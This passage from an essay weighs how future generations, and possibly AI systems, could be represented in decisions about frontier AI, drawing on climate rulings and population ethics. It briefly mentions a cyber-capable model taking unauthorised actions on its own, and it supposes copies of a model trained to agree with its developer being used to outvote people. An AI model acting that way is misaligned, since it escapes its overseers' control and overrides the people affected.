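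Limiting access is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it does less to prevent Astra from taking unauthorised actions on its own. OpenAI's safety work on the model was meant to address both dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An organisation can become a target whether or not it has an OpenAI account, as the targeting of Hugging Face in July showed.

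Users also have interests. Astra's gradual release frustrated many of them, and Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Customers can reasonably want a product they pay for, but a developer that consulted only its users would hear mostly from people who expected to gain from a release.

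### Children who sued for the unborn

Courts have had to decide whether anyone may sue on behalf of people who do not exist yet. In 1990 a group of Filipino children, through their parents, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran. They wanted him to cancel all timber licences and issue no more, and they claimed to represent generations not yet born as well as their own. A trial court dismissed the case, *Oposa v. Factoran*, but the Supreme Court revived it in July 1993.

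The Philippine Supreme Court held that the children could sue for later generations because "every generation has a responsibility to the next" to preserve nature. The court reasoned that the children were also carrying out that responsibility by asserting their own right to a healthy environment. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Minors Oposa v. Secretary of the Department of Environment and Natural Resources* (1993), which contains the passage, adds that courts in Bangladesh and India have cited the case.

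The ruling did less for unborn people than its fame suggests. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without cancelling any licences, and it apparently went no further. The children could have sued on their own behalf, so the claim for the unborn made little difference to the result. The judges also did not explain how to choose between rival representatives of the unborn. A logger's children, for example, might have claimed that later generations would prefer the jobs and roads the timber could pay for.

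### Freedom after 2030

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more cautious approach in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. A 2019 law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but it set out very little for the years afterwards. The people who complained included German children and 15 people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court's reasoning went roughly like this:

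1. The German constitution obliges the state to work towards climate neutrality.
2. Germany can therefore emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide.
3. Whatever people emit before 2030 leaves less for later.
4. Future governments would have to restrict driving, heating and manufacturing more severely to make up for it.
5. Nobody can yet remove the gas from the air on a large scale, so the law already threatens the later freedom of people alive now, and they can sue before the restrictions arrive.

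The judges described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* (Krämer-Hoppe, 2021) regards these as a new dimension of human rights. The judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to make better rules for the period after 2030. They also held that people could be individually affected even though the restrictions would reach virtually everyone in Germany. This holding contradicts the US government's argument in the collider case that a danger to the whole world was not personal to the man who sued.

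The judges did not extend the same protection to future generations, which in their view "do not yet carry any fundamental rights". The state has a duty to protect future generations, but no one can enforce that duty by claiming that those generations' rights have been violated. Two environmental associations that tried to sue as "advocates of nature" also failed.

The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about freedom, because German restrictions would never apply to them. That argument resembles the all-subjected principle and has the same weakness, since emissions can harm people whom German law does not bind. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the judges did not decide whether Germany owed these people any protection, because they found that Germany had not breached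 any such duty.

A German teenager could try a similar argument about AI. For example, if a developer publicly released the weights of a dangerous model, a later government might have to monitor everyone's computers to prevent attacks. The release would be irreversible, and the teenager would live under the restrictions. But AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget, so it would be harder to show that permitting a release now would make later restrictions necessary.

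The argument is also weakest against human extinction, the worst outcome, because no government would be left to restrict anybody. The teenager would have to rely on the state's duty to protect life. The judges gave parliament a lot of leeway in meeting that duty and found that it had not failed to do so.

### The non-identity problem

A deeper difficulty with claiming that today's decisions harm people not yet born is that those decisions also affect who is born. Suppose a government lets companies automate most jobs within ten years instead of fifty. Many people move and meet different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway have children at different times, and a child conceived a month later is a different person. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the slower policy.

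Suppose also that these people have little political influence but are glad to be alive, and that the slower policy would have led to different people with better lives. The faster policy then seems worse. But the people who exist cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

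Many philosophers conclude that a choice can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off. That seems right, but then the all-affected principle needs a broader definition of "affected" than being made worse off. The problem does not arise for children who are already alive, which is an advantage of the German court's approach.

### How many votes for people who may never exist?

In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius examines what would happen if future people had representatives. He imagines that every possible future person has a "guardian angel" who knows that person's interests and votes on that person's behalf. As in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme, the weight of each vote is proportional to the person's stake.

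To cast a vote, a guardian has to know whether existing can be better for someone than never existing at all. Philosophers disagree about this, and the answer can change the result. For example, suppose the choice is between two futures that have nobody in common, and that it makes no difference to anyone alive now:

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 billion | 200 billion |
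| Well-being of each person | 100 | 1 |
| Votes if existing can be better than never existing | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Votes if it cannot | 0 | 0 |

If existing can be better for a person than never existing, future B wins the vote, although life there is barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius shows that, under certain assumptions, the future with the largest total well-being always wins. Enough possible people could therefore outvote everyone alive today. Some readers may see that as a reason to reject this form of representation, but Arrhenius notes that others could see it as a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

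If existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, people who would exist only if a training run or release goes ahead, or only if it does not, have no stake in the choice. Most future people are in this position, so people alive now would usually decide alone.

The disagreement matters most for extinction. On one view, the guardians of the 10¹⁷ future people in Kent's calculation would dominate any vote on extinction risk, and on the other they would have nothing to vote on. However, if superintelligence could allow many more people to live good lives, the guardians of those people might vote to build it.

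### Trustees

There is a good case for giving future people trustees, even though real trustees would know much less than guardian angels. Courts appoint guardians for small children and for patients in comas, because people can have interests without being able to express them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat future people the same way, choosing whichever trustee is most likely to account for their interests correctly. Without a trustee, future people are at a disadvantage in any decision that brings profits now and dangers later.

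Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that the whole electorate could act as the trustee. Arrhenius objects that they do not explain why it would be suitable. Living voters have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from the risk. A separate official might do better. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but cannot veto them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 but never appointed another, and the future people whom the commissioner represented could not object.

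The main objection is that nobody can check whether a trustee represents future people correctly. A child can grow up and take a bad guardian to court, and voters can remove a politician, but future people can't do either until long after the decision. One trustee might support a training run because it could lead to cures, another might oppose it because it could lead to extinction, and neither could ask the people they represent. Whoever appoints the trustee could therefore pick someone who already holds the view they want.

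A Philippine judge, Marvic Leonen, raised a related worry in a 2014 case about an American warship that had run aground on a reef. He warned that lawsuits on behalf of unborn generations could prevent those generations from making their own arguments later. The same could happen with AI if a developer treated a trustee's agreement to a release as settling the matter.

Limiting the trustee's job would weaken the objection. Almost any future people would want to survive, to be able to reverse their predecessors' mistakes, and to know what risks their predecessors had accepted. A trustee could defend these interests without guessing what jobs or entertainment people will prefer in 2150. Arrhenius leaves open whether representatives should have a vote, a veto or only a part in the discussion. For frontier AI, the power to delay an irreversible step, perhaps by a year, seems easier to justify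 than a vote on every model. This power would help protect future people, but it would not amount to their consent.

### AI systems as members

Some theorists have asked whether AI systems could belong to the group that decides. In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg reject the argument that only human beings can be members of a democratic body, because associations of towns or companies already have members that are not individual people. But they think that a member must not only be affected or bound by a decision but also be an agent, which on a demanding view means being able to recognise an authority as legitimate, and be conscious or able to feel. They consider it uncertain whether any AI system will ever meet these conditions. Membership would also create a practical problem. If each copy of a model had a vote, a developer could train a model to agree with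 it, run a million copies, and outvote the people its next training run put at risk.
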